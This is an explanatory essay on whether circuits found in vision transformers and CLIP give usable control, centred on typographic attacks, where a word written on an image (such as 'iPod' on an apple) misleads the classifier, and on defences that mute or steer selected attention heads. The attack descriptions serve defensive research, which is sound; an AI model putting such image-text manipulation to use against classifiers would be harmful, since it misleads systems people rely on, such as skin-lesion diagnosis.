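# Whether circuits found in vision models give usable control over what the models do

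## How image models compute, and what it means to control them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network by taking apart the computation inside it. In image models, researchers look for circuits: small sets of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour. Some researchers now also intervene on the circuits they find. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, switched off a small set of components in a widely used kind of image model and reported that words placed in a picture then caused fewer errors. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, reported a similar correction from intervening on selected connections. Whether such results amount to usable control, and whether they are due to the circuit, depends on how they compare with methods that don't look for circuits. Judging that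 requires a rough understanding of how these models turn a picture into an answer.

### Patches, heads and a running sum

Most of the models are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. A text transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are roughly words. A vision transformer gets its tokens by cutting the image into a grid of square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, three colour values per pixel, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector whose width stays the same through the whole model. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three model sizes, that width also happens to be 768. The model then adds a position embedding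 to each vector to encode the patch's place in the grid.

The model adds an extra vector, called the class token, to the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no part of the image and starts out identical for every image. It picks up information from the patches layer by layer, and its final state serves as the model's summary of the image. Anything that affects the classification must eventually reach the class token, so Hufe and colleagues intervene only on it.

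Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and tokens exchange information only through these heads. To update a token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens (the weights sum to one), takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the token. If a head puts most of its weight on the patches that cover a wheel when it updates the class token, information about the wheel moves into the class token. The MLP block is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, giving 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, and about 86 million parameters. The largest version has 32 layers and 632 million parameters.

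The operation that matters most for control is the addition. No block overwrites a token's vector; each computes a contribution and adds it to what is already there. In the form that Żukowska and colleagues use, the vector r at layer l becomes

r(l+1) = r(l) + (sum of the outputs of the heads in layer l) + (output of the MLP block in layer l).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The formula simplifies a little, since it leaves out normalisation steps and the fact that the MLP block in a standard vision transformer receives the stream after the heads have added to it. But it shows why editing such a model might be possible. In ViT-Base, the final class token is its starting vector plus 156 contributions, each from an identifiable head or MLP block, so one can remove a single term without removing the others. However, every later block takes the stream as its input, so removing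 an early term also changes the later ones, and researchers can only find out how by running the experiment.

### CLIP, and an apple labelled "iPod"

The first vision transformers ended in a classifier for a fixed list of classes. OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) doesn't use a fixed list. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Some of their image networks were vision transformers, and others were convolutional networks, an older type. Each network outputs an embedding, which is a vector in a space the two networks share. For a batch of N image-text pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one) of the true pairs and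 lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's own text from that many candidates.

Classification uses the same matching. The user puts each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." The text network embeds the sentences, the image network embeds the picture, and the model picks the label whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. A softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching an earlier network trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled images. Using the sentence template instead of bare labels improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%.

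Radford and colleagues list reading text in images among the skills that CLIP learned in training. As a side effect, CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod when the apple has a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduces this example from OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's 2021 post *Multimodal neurons* introduced the name "typographic attack" for this trick and noted that it requires only a pen and paper.

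Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the article behind that post. They pasted a word onto ImageNet photographs at eight fixed positions. For one photograph of a chihuahua, the model's top answer had been "Chihuahua", at only 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the picture, "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. Across 1,000 images, the word "trash" moved 95.4% to the class "waste container", while "$$$" moved 36.4% to "piggy bank", though both covered only about 7% of the pixels. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images for which the model gives the label written in the image (or, as with "trash", the class that the word is meant to trigger). Because this rate can vary so much with the word, two defences tested on different words may have faced attacks of very different strength.

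The error with the apple is harder to define than it seems, because the picture does contain the word "iPod", and a caption that mentions an iPod would be a fair match for it. CLIP's training objective doesn't distinguish a picture *of* an iPod from a picture with "iPod" written in it. Anyone who wants to correct the error therefore has to decide how much of the model's reading ability they are willing to lose. Hufe and colleagues openly accept this loss, calling their corrected models "dyslexic" and recommending them for uses where manipulation by text is a bigger risk than the inability to read.

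### The car detector

The first circuits in image models came from a convolutional network called InceptionV1. A neuron in such a network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it responds to the pattern it detects wherever that pattern appears. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. One of their examples is a neuron in a middle layer that detects cars. Its incoming weights favour wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three neurons in the preceding layer with the largest weights into the car neuron respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, which gives a simple circuit of four neurons and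 three connections.

Olah and colleagues wrote that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. For instance, weakening the connection from the wheel neuron to the car neuron should make the car neuron respond less to wheels. Researchers can therefore test a claim about a circuit by editing its weights and checking whether the prediction was wrong.

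In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Another neuron in the network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Switching that neuron off to suppress cars would probably also affect how the network responds to cats.

Mixed neurons like these are one reason researchers disagree about what a circuit should be made of. Hufe and colleagues describe a node circuit, which lists components, in their case attention heads. Żukowska and colleagues describe an edge circuit, which lists the connections between components. They argue that a component can belong to several circuits, and that cutting one of its connections leaves the others in place. But edge circuits require a larger search. ViT-Base has 144 heads but 9,504 head-to-head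 connections, assuming each head can feed every head in every later layer and leaving out the MLP blocks.

### Activation patching and faithfulness

Olah and colleagues could work out much of the car circuit from the weights. This is harder in a transformer, because the amount of information an attention head moves from one token to another depends on the image. Researchers therefore change the activations, the internal vectors the model computes for a given input, and observe the effect on the output.

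The standard technique is activation patching. A researcher takes a photograph of a zebra and uses an image-editing model to make a second version, with the zebra painted out and the background filled in. The researcher runs the model on both images and stores the activations, then runs it on the edited image again, replacing one head's output with the output that head gave for the original. If the model answers "zebra" again, that head carries information about the zebra. The researcher can also patch in the other direction, using the head's output from the edited image in a run on the original, to see whether the model still answers "zebra". Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such work on language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that patching and ablation are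 the same operations whether a researcher uses them to find the responsible component or to change what the model does. This helps explain why researchers so easily move from saying they have located a mechanism to saying they can control it.

Results also depend on how much of the model one patches. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions about where objects in a picture lie relative to each other. On a scale where 1 is complete recovery, patching single heads in the image encoder recovered at most 0.05 in Gemma and 0.025 in two other models, while patching the encoder's whole output recovered 0.98 to 1.0. The encoder's output therefore contains the information, and the suggested explanation is that the encoder spreads it thinly over many image tokens. A search that patched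 one head at a time would have found no circuit in the encoder and could have led to the wrong conclusion that the encoder does not matter.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ask how much of the behaviour survives when the model may compute only with that circuit. This is its faithfulness. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if

(performance of the full model) − (performance with only the circuit) ≤ ε,

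where ε is a small tolerance chosen in advance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a circuit that scores 89% on a task where the full model scores 90% would pass. "Only the circuit" has a technical meaning here: connections inside the circuit carry activations from the real image, and all other connections carry activations from the corrupted one. The choice of corrupted image therefore shapes the answer. If the editing model removes the zebra but leaves the savannah, the connections outside the circuit still supply the savannah, and the circuit has to account only for what the animal adds.

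Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by keeping the circuit and disabling the rest of the model. Correcting a model usually means doing the reverse, disabling the circuit and keeping the rest. If the model has a second route to the same answer, a circuit could pass the faithfulness test even though disabling it leaves the answer unchanged.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, in order to change its output. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes steering in language models as shifting the residual stream at some layer. The remaining layers then process the shifted state as they would any other.

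Steering shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction, commonly computed as a difference of means. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the usual form. The method records activations at one layer for a set A of inputs that show the behaviour to suppress and a set B of inputs that show the behaviour to encourage, then computes v = mean(B) − mean(A). It replaces each new activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several variants that differ in how many contrasting examples they use and where in the model they take the activations. One uses a single pair of prompts, and another works on individual attention heads. All of these come from work on text, but the arithmetic does not require text. For typographic attacks, the natural contrast is between pictures with a misleading word and the same pictures without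 it.

Suppose, as a toy example, that each activation has two numbers. Two attacked images give (3, 5) and (1, 3), and the same images without the writing give (3, 2) and (1, 2). The means are (2, 4) and (2, 2). Subtracting the clean mean from the attacked mean gives v = (0, 2), a vector that points towards the attack. For a new attacked image with activation h = (3, 4), subtracting v gives (3, 2), which is closer to the clean mean. But the same subtraction applies to every image, including clean ones. It moves a clean image at (3, 0) to (3, −2), which may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

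Directional ablation avoids this by removing only as much of v as the activation contains. Żukowska and colleagues use the following version:

h' = h − a·ReLU(c)·v, with c = (h·v)/(v·v).

Here c is the number of copies of v in h, ReLU(c) equals c when c is positive and zero otherwise, and a is the strength. For h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), the dot product h·v is 3×0 + 4×2 = 8 and v·v is 4, so c = 8/4 = 2. At full strength, a = 1, the result is (3, 4) − 2·(0, 2) = (3, 0), which removes the part of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. At half strength, a = 0.5, the result is (3, 4) − (0, 2) = (3, 2). The clean image at (3, 0) has c = 0, so it doesn't change.

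The ReLU leaves activations that point away from the attack unchanged. Without it, c would be −2 for h = (3, −4), and the formula would move the activation up to (3, 0), towards the attack. The length of v does not affect the result. With v = (0, 1), c doubles to 4 and the outcome is the same, whereas in plain addition a longer vector gives a stronger push. A strength above 1 overshoots, so a = 2 moves the original example to (3, −4).

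Żukowska and colleagues compute a separate v for each component in their circuit and apply the formula only along the circuit's connections, but one could apply it to an entire layer without first finding a circuit. Their method uses the direction to determine what to remove and the circuit to determine where. Circuits and directions are therefore less sharply opposed than the labels suggest, and Olah and colleagues had already defined the features in their circuits as directions in a layer's activations. One can test the circuit's contribution fairly directly by steering with the same recipe inside and outside the circuit.

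Training and weight editing instead change the weights once, and every later run uses the new ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a targeted form in which gradient descent updates a chosen subset of weights while the rest stay frozen. This also requires choosing where to act, and a circuit might or might not help with that choice.

### What counts as control

The simplest requirement is that the target behaviour changes in the intended direction. If an attack makes a model classify an apple as an iPod, the intervention has to make it answer "apple" again. A lower attack success rate does not establish this, because a model that answers "toaster" to every picture has also stopped answering "iPod". Żukowska and colleagues therefore report both the attack success rate and accuracy on the attacked images.

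Other behaviour should stay the same, a property called selectivity. Hufe and colleagues stop adding heads to the circuit when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point or more. Rajaram and colleagues measure classes that contain a suppressed concept separately from those that do not. Selectivity is hard to check because "other behaviour" has no natural boundary. For example, testing a model on photographs without writing will not show whether it can still read a street sign.

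The effect should also grow predictably with the strength of the intervention. In directional ablation, half the strength removes half of the unwanted part of the activation, but later layers are nonlinear and the final step picks a single answer, so the output may barely change and then flip. The effect on the output therefore has to be tested at a range of strengths. Hufe and colleagues did this for the heads in their circuit. They varied the share of attention that the class token gives to itself, rather than to the patches, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the attacks became less effective as the share rose.

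Finally, the intervention has to work on pictures that weren't used to find it, preferably with new words, lettering and positions. Hufe and colleagues chose attention heads using ImageNet photographs with computer-generated text, then tested the intervention on pictures of food and aircraft and on photographs of real-world attacks. A method that passes all these tests may still succeed because of something other than the circuit, so Żukowska and colleagues repeated their steering on random circuits of the same size and checked that the benefit disappeared.

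Researchers disagree about which kind of method will best meet these requirements. Some think precise control needs circuits, because without a map of the computation one can't predict what else an intervention will affect. Others think a good direction or a few features from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary) are enough, and that mapping the circuit adds little. A third group thinks training or weight editing works better, whether or not anyone can explain what changed inside the model.

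## The case for circuits: switching off neurons and attention heads

The simplest way to use a circuit is to switch it off. Three research groups have done this to stop CLIP from naming the words in a picture instead of the object. They differ mainly in how they choose what to switch off, which affects whether a success is evidence about how the model works or only shows that the search went well.

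### Tracing neurons from layer to layer

Rajaram and colleagues presented the oldest of these methods, Cross-Layer Attribution, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. It automates the tracing that Olah and colleagues did by hand for the car detector. The user supplies a few dozen images of a concept, and the method looks for neurons in successive layers that respond to those images and drive one another. For a neuron m in one layer and a neuron n in the next, the score is

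score(m, n) = |a(m)| × ∂‖a(n)‖/∂a(m),

averaged over the images. The first factor is the size of m's activation. The second is a gradient: how much the overall response of n grows when m's activation rises slightly. A neuron needs both to score well. With an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, it scores only 0.1, while a quieter neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1.

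The user also fixes a number k of neurons per layer. The method starts with the k neurons in the first layer that have the largest total score over the whole next layer. In each following layer, it picks the k neurons with the largest total score from those just chosen. It then goes backwards, choosing again in each layer the k neurons that most affect the chosen ones in the layer above. It repeats the forward and backward passes until the set stops changing. With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, Rajaram and colleagues recovered all four neurons of the hand-traced car circuit, along with other neurons that respond to cars.

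They switch a circuit off in two ways. Edge pruning sets the circuit's neurons in its first layer to zero, but lets the change affect only the circuit's own neurons in the second layer. It resets every other neuron in that layer to its activation from a normal run. Circuit pruning sets the circuit's neurons to zero in all of its layers and resets everything outside the circuit in the same way. Both isolate the circuit better than ordinary ablation, because the edit can't alter neurons outside the circuit in the layers being edited. Both require a normal run first to store the activations, so each image goes through the model twice.

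Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish to test the method on a model whose intermediate concepts they knew. Each image shows two small photographs on a plain background, and the combination determines the class, so a tabby cat and a pair of pajamas make "tabby-pajama". They combined 10 ImageNet classes into 20 pairs and fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 60,000 images. They then traced a circuit for each single concept from 25 images and applied edge pruning. If the tabby circuit carries the concept "tabby", pruning it should make the model worse at recognizing every class that contains a tabby without affecting the other classes.

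Pruning the traced circuit lowered accuracy on the classes with the concept, and the controls make this result more convincing. Pruning random neurons had a negligible effect, as did pruning the neurons with the largest weights, although large weights had been the clue in the hand-traced car circuit. Pruning the most active neurons lowered accuracy on the classes with the concept considerably, but much less than pruning the traced circuit did. The most active neurons and the traced ones overlapped little, which suggests that many neurons respond strongly to a concept without much influence on the answer. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, because the model misclassified fewer of their images as classes with the pruned concept.

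The errors were also of the expected kind. When Rajaram and colleagues pruned the sports-car circuit and gave the model an image of a sports car with a loafer, it spread its probability about evenly over all the classes that contain a loafer. So the model still detected the loafer and had lost only the sports car. Pruning larger tabby circuits gradually lowered the probability of the correct answer. This is about as selective as an intervention on a circuit gets, but the conditions were favourable. Fine-tuning had trained the model to build its answers out of exactly these ten parts, and an ordinary model may not divide its work so neatly.

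Rajaram and colleagues' test on CLIP is closer to practice but less well controlled. The model had to classify a traffic light as red or green when the name of the opposite colour was written on the image. The researchers used 50 images to trace a circuit that detects the text. Pruning only 6% of the edges in one layer then raised accuracy on images with the misleading text from 3% to 87%.

Part of that rise is easier to get than it looks, because a model that ignored the picture would score 50% on a choice between two answers. Getting from 3% to 50% only requires that the text stop determining the answer; the remaining 37 points are the evidence that the model now uses the colour of the light. Rajaram and colleagues also tried three layers and a range of circuit widths, and they describe no validation images separate from the 100 test images, so they seem to have chosen the layer and width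 using the test images. This probably inflates the 87% by a few points, but it can't account for a rise of 84. A larger problem is that they report neither a random-neuron control for CLIP, as they did for CatFish, nor the pruned model's accuracy on pictures without an attack. The experiment shows that a small edit can defeat one attack on one choice between two answers.

### Finding the heads that look at text

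Hufe and colleagues extended the idea to vision transformers and to many more classes with Dyslexify, a method published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The first step is to find where the model represents the written word. To do this, they pasted the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer. These simple classifiers test whether an activation contains a given piece of information, and here one predicted the object and the other the written word.

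The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the model and then improved abruptly, passing 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models that Hufe and colleagues tested, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tended to lower it. The researchers concluded that attention heads bring the word into the class token, so they looked for the circuit only among heads. But a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so these results did not yet show that any head affects the model's output.

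To rank the heads, they defined a Typographic Attention Score. For each image, they divided the class token's attention to text patches by its attention to all patches. If the class token in a head gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.3 to text patches and 0.2 to other patches, the ratio is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A head's score is the sum of these ratios over 10,000 photographs with text pasted along the bottom edge. In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the model, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy began to climb only after the layers that contain these heads.

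Since the text was always at the bottom, a head that favours the bottom of any picture would also score well. Hufe and colleagues have evidence against that explanation for the top-scoring head in ViT-B. They compared how much attention the head gave to patches in ordinary photographs and in photographs with text added at random places. In a random pair with one image of each kind, the image with added text would get more attention 88.7% of the time. Some ordinary photographs also drew a lot of attention from the head, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

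A greedy search picks the circuit's heads. It goes down the ranking, tries switching off each head along with those already chosen, and never revises earlier choices. It skips a head if switching it off doesn't improve accuracy on attacked images. The search stops when switching off a head would help but would push the accuracy loss on ordinary images past the one-point limit, or after ten skips in a row. In this method, switching off a head removes only its contribution to the class token.

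The resulting circuits are small. Hufe and colleagues also measured what the models lose, by giving them pictures of single words and a short list of candidates to choose from:

| Model | Heads switched off | Share of all heads | Words read correctly, before | Words read correctly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 5.6% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 10.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 6.2% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
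| ViT-G | 29 | 6.0% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 4.5% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

The shares are based on 12 heads per layer in every model. Larger vision transformers usually have 16, so their circuits would be an even smaller share of the whole.

Switching off eight heads in ViT-B recovered nearly three quarters of the accuracy lost to the added words on ImageNet-100. It also removed more than half of the model's ability to read single words. That loss doesn't appear in the accuracy on ordinary photographs, which is all the one-point limit covers.

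Hufe and colleagues went beyond switching heads off and changed where the heads attend. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that detects no text can direct the class token's attention back to the class token, where it has little effect. Turning up this self-attention in all the circuit's heads weakened the attack. Turning it down, which shifts the heads' attention to the image patches, made the attack stronger than in the untouched model. General damage to the model could explain the weaker attack but would not easily explain the stronger one.

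They also tried the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs, where an attack means writing a false diagnosis on the image. They chose the heads using ISIC2019, a collection in which the model has to separate benign from malignant lesions. The attack cut accuracy there from 77.8% to 55.2%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 70.9%. On a second collection, labelled Melanoma, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1% and recovered to 81.4%. The recovery was weaker where the task was harder. On HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 19.5% and recovered only to 24.4%, less than a third of the loss. On images without an attack, Dyslexify changed accuracy by half a point or less in three of the four collections. On HAM10k it raised accuracy by 4.5 points, which nobody has explained. The experiment is good evidence that the heads matter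 in a model retrained for another field, but accuracies of 20 to 36% on the harder collections are too low for a clinic, with or without an attack.

### Measuring what the heads pass on

Attention weights show where a head attends, but a head can attend strongly to a patch and still pass on nothing distinctive from it. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed a score that accounts for both the attention and what the head passes on, and they replaced the greedy search with a threshold.

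Write v(j) for the vector that a head derives from token j, and A(j) for the attention weight that the class token gives it. Pick some direction u, which might or might not stand for a concept. Then V(j) = v(j)·u is the amount of u at token j, and F = ΣA(j)V(j) is the amount of u in the head's output. Liu and colleagues ask how F changes when the head attends slightly more to token j. Attention weights come from a softmax over raw scores s(j), and differentiating through it gives

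∂F/∂s(j) = A(j)·(V(j) − F).

The minus sign appears because the attention weights sum to one. More attention to one token means less for the others, so F rises only if that token contains more of u than the current average. A token scores zero if it receives no attention or contains an average amount of u.

If four patches have attention weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and amounts of u equal to 5, 5, 0 and 0, then F = 2 + 1 = 3, and the four gradients are 0.8, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Liu and colleagues keep the positive gradients and set the negative ones to zero. If the text covers the first and third patches, the average over text patches is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the average over the other patches is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The normalised text score is the text average divided by the sum of the two averages, here 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. A score near 1 means that the head draws this direction almost entirely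 from the text.

The method still needs directions, which Liu and colleagues draw at random, using 16 per dimension, or 1,024 for a head with 64 dimensions. Other researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find them. Most random directions mix many concepts, but if a single draw has a probability p of separating text from everything else, K draws include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, 459 draws give a 99% chance. They argue that this "lottery" is practical inside a single head, where few other concepts interfere, but would need far more draws in the full residual stream.

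It isn't clear, though, that the method works because some random directions happen to stand for text. A head's final score is the mean over all its random directions, including those that don't. V(j) − F equals (v(j) − o)·u, where o is the head's output, and over many random directions the positive part of that product averages to a value proportional to the length of v(j) − o. So the score roughly multiplies the attention each patch gets by the distance between its vector and the head's output, then compares the results for text patches and other patches. That is a sensible measure of whether text stands out in what the head passes on, but it doesn't require finding any direction that stands for text. It would also explain why the choice of random directions hardly affects the results. On RTA-100, a collection of attacked photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy over four random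 seeds was at most 0.2 points for every model.

Liu and colleagues compute the scores in the last 20% of the layers, using 1,280 unlabelled images with text added at the margins. They select heads that score more than a chosen number of standard deviations above their layer's mean, with a default of one. In those heads, they move all of the class token's attention onto itself, which is the extreme setting of the parameter that Hufe and colleagues vary. Finding the heads took 7.5 to 46 seconds, depending on the model. Hufe and colleagues ran Dyslexify's search on the full ImageNet-100 training set and on different hardware, and it took about an hour for ViT-B and nearly seven hours for ViT-H.

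The intervention works across a range of thresholds. In ViT-H, accuracy on RTA-100 was 53.4% without intervention. Thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 selected 24, 15 and 4 heads, and raised accuracy to 75.9%, 76.3% and 66.5% respectively. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs was 83.2%, 83.3% and 83.9%, compared with 83.8% for the original model. Switching off four heads gave more than half of the best gain with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, and switching off 24 heads instead of 15 gave no further gain.

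### An explanation or a search result?

On these results, the case for switching off circuits is strong. A handful of heads accounts for much of the attack's effect. Finding them takes under a minute with unlabelled pictures, and switching them off changes no weights and is reversible. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, a November 2026 follow-up by the same group, Liu, Ye and colleagues tested five strengths of the intervention on five CLIP models. Accuracy under attack rose steadily with strength, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

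The intervention can also be conditional. In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues record the usual size of each selected head's contribution to the class token on text-free images, and mute the head only when its contribution on a new image is unusually large. In ViT-bigG, this cut the loss on ordinary photographs from 3.3 points to 0.4, but it also reduced protection under attack on most test sets. It's hard to see how one would do this without knowing which heads to monitor.

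These results don't settle whether the heads form a typographic circuit in any sense beyond their effect on accuracy. Dyslexify uses a ranking by attention to text as its starting hypothesis, but it selects heads by whether switching them off improves accuracy under attack, and a head can pass that test whatever its function is.

This worry is serious because muting random heads can also improve accuracy on attacked images. For each of the five models, the follow-up by Liu and colleagues muted 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each the same size as the set its own method had selected. On attacked ImageNet-100 images, the average random set changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model. Muting the selected heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. On ordinary images, the random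 sets lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, much more than the selected heads did. So the choice of heads matters. But the best random sets still raised accuracy on attacked images by 11.7 to 16.5 points, so someone could get a respectable defence by trying 20 random sets and keeping the best, without knowing what the heads do. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation of the heads is correct. Hufe and colleagues don't report a comparison with random heads.

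This objection applies less to the follow-up, because one version of its selection method doesn't use accuracy. Liu and colleagues train a sparse dictionary for each late layer, with separate features for each head, and collect the images that activate each feature most. The images for an object feature look alike, while those for a writing feature have little in common except that they contain text. Heads with many writing features go into the circuit. The resulting gain under attack therefore confirms a prediction. But this version can't be called training-free, because the dictionaries have to be trained.

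The accuracy of the prediction depends on the model. Liu and colleagues also muted each late head on its own and compared its measured effect with its place in the ranking. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.71 in ViT-B and 0.40 in ViT-H. In ViT-H, the larger model, the ranking is only a rough guide to the effect of muting any single head.

They also tested what the heads respond to. Ranking heads by text score using scrambled letter shapes instead of real words gave almost the same order in ViT-B (correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H (0.79). The heads seem to detect the look of writing, whether or not it spells anything. In ViT-H, replacing the writing with patterns or plain bars made the ranking nearly useless for predicting which heads matter. In ViT-B, however, rankings based on a solid or blank border predicted the important heads about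 as well as those based on real text. Some of ViT-B's "text heads" may therefore attend partly to borders, and methods that paste text at the edge of the picture can't separate the two effects.

The follow-up's sharper criticism of Dyslexify is that a head's attention to a text patch doesn't prove that the head passes on the text, so the greedy search may rest on correlation. In the dial experiment, forcing the heads to attend to the patches strengthened the attack, which answers the criticism for the circuit as a whole. But Hufe and colleagues adjusted all the heads together, so the experiment doesn't show whether any particular head passes on the text.

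It is also unclear how stable the search is. Hufe and colleagues report that a much smaller random subset of the data gives nearly identical circuits. But when Liu and colleagues reran Dyslexify for their ECCV paper with attention scores from about 1,280 images, ViT-H reached 53.9% on a set of attacked photographs, compared with 72.2% for the original circuit. ViT-g improved from 67.2% to 75.6%. The set has fewer than 200 images, so some of the difference is noise, but ViT-H's 18-point drop amounts to more than 30 images. The search probably returned different heads for at least some models.

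The best evidence that Dyslexify found heads involved in reading text is that switching them off made every model worse at reading single words, by 12 to 31 points on the short lists of candidates. This is also the method's main drawback. The search only looked at how well the models classified objects, so there would be no reason to expect this loss if the chosen heads had merely happened to improve that score. Switching them off also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three collections of attacked photographs, mostly with words on sticky notes, that played no part in the search, as we would expect if the heads handle text.

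The circuit explains fairly little. Its heads are some of the places where information about writing enters the class token, but not all of them, since ViT-bigG still picks the right word more than half the time with its circuit switched off. A list of heads also doesn't show how the model recognises letters, which earlier components supply the heads, or what later layers do with the result. Switching off a head removes everything it sends to the class token, useful or not, which is why Żukowska and colleagues look for circuits made of connections instead.

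## The case for circuits: steering along selected connections

In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues published Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), a method that finds the connections behind a behaviour and then steers the model along them. The aim is to change what a head sends to a few later components and leave the rest of its output unchanged.

### The model as a graph

Vi-CD treats a vision transformer as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge links each of them to every later component that can read its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one term for one receiver and leave it alone for the others. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to component v as

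input(v) = Σ [ i(u,v) × z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) × z′(u) ],

summed over the earlier components u. Here z(u) is the output of u in the current run, z′(u) is its stored output for the corrupted image, and i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose three earlier components contribute 2, 1 and 4 to a receiver when the picture shows a zebra, and 2, 0 and 1 after an editing program removes the zebra. With all three edges intact, the input is 7. Cutting the first edge changes nothing, because that component contributes 2 either way (it may respond to the grass). Cutting only the third edge lowers the input to 4, because that contribution falls from 4 to 1.

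A full graph of this kind is large. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model with the same 12 layers of 12 heads as ViT-Base. Most of these edges exist because each head has three separate inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it passes on. Żukowska and colleagues shrink the graph by giving the attention heads a shared input node. If each layer has one such node, an earlier component needs one edge instead of 36 to reach the layer's attention block, and the whole graph has about 2,200 edges.

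The smaller graph is also coarser. Heads behind a shared node have the same incoming edges, so a circuit can't send an early head's output to one of them but not another, unless it disconnects the other head entirely. This loses some of the precision expected from selecting individual edges, even before the search begins.

### Pruning one connection at a time

To find the circuit for a class, Żukowska and colleagues take 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly. They pair each with a copy without the object and run a version of ACDC, a search algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced for language models in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

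ACDC works backwards through the whole graph from the output. At each component, it replaces what one incoming edge carries with the corrupted version. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC permanently removes the edge and tests the next one on the smaller graph. Conmy and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model has to continue with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

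ACDC normally measures the change in the model's whole probability distribution. Vi-CD uses only the target logit, the raw score of the correct class, and keeps an edge if cutting it changes that score by more than a threshold. The paper's appendix reverses this rule, but that would keep the least important edges, so the reversal is probably a slip. Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold separately for each class, aiming for circuits that retain over 80% of the model's performance.

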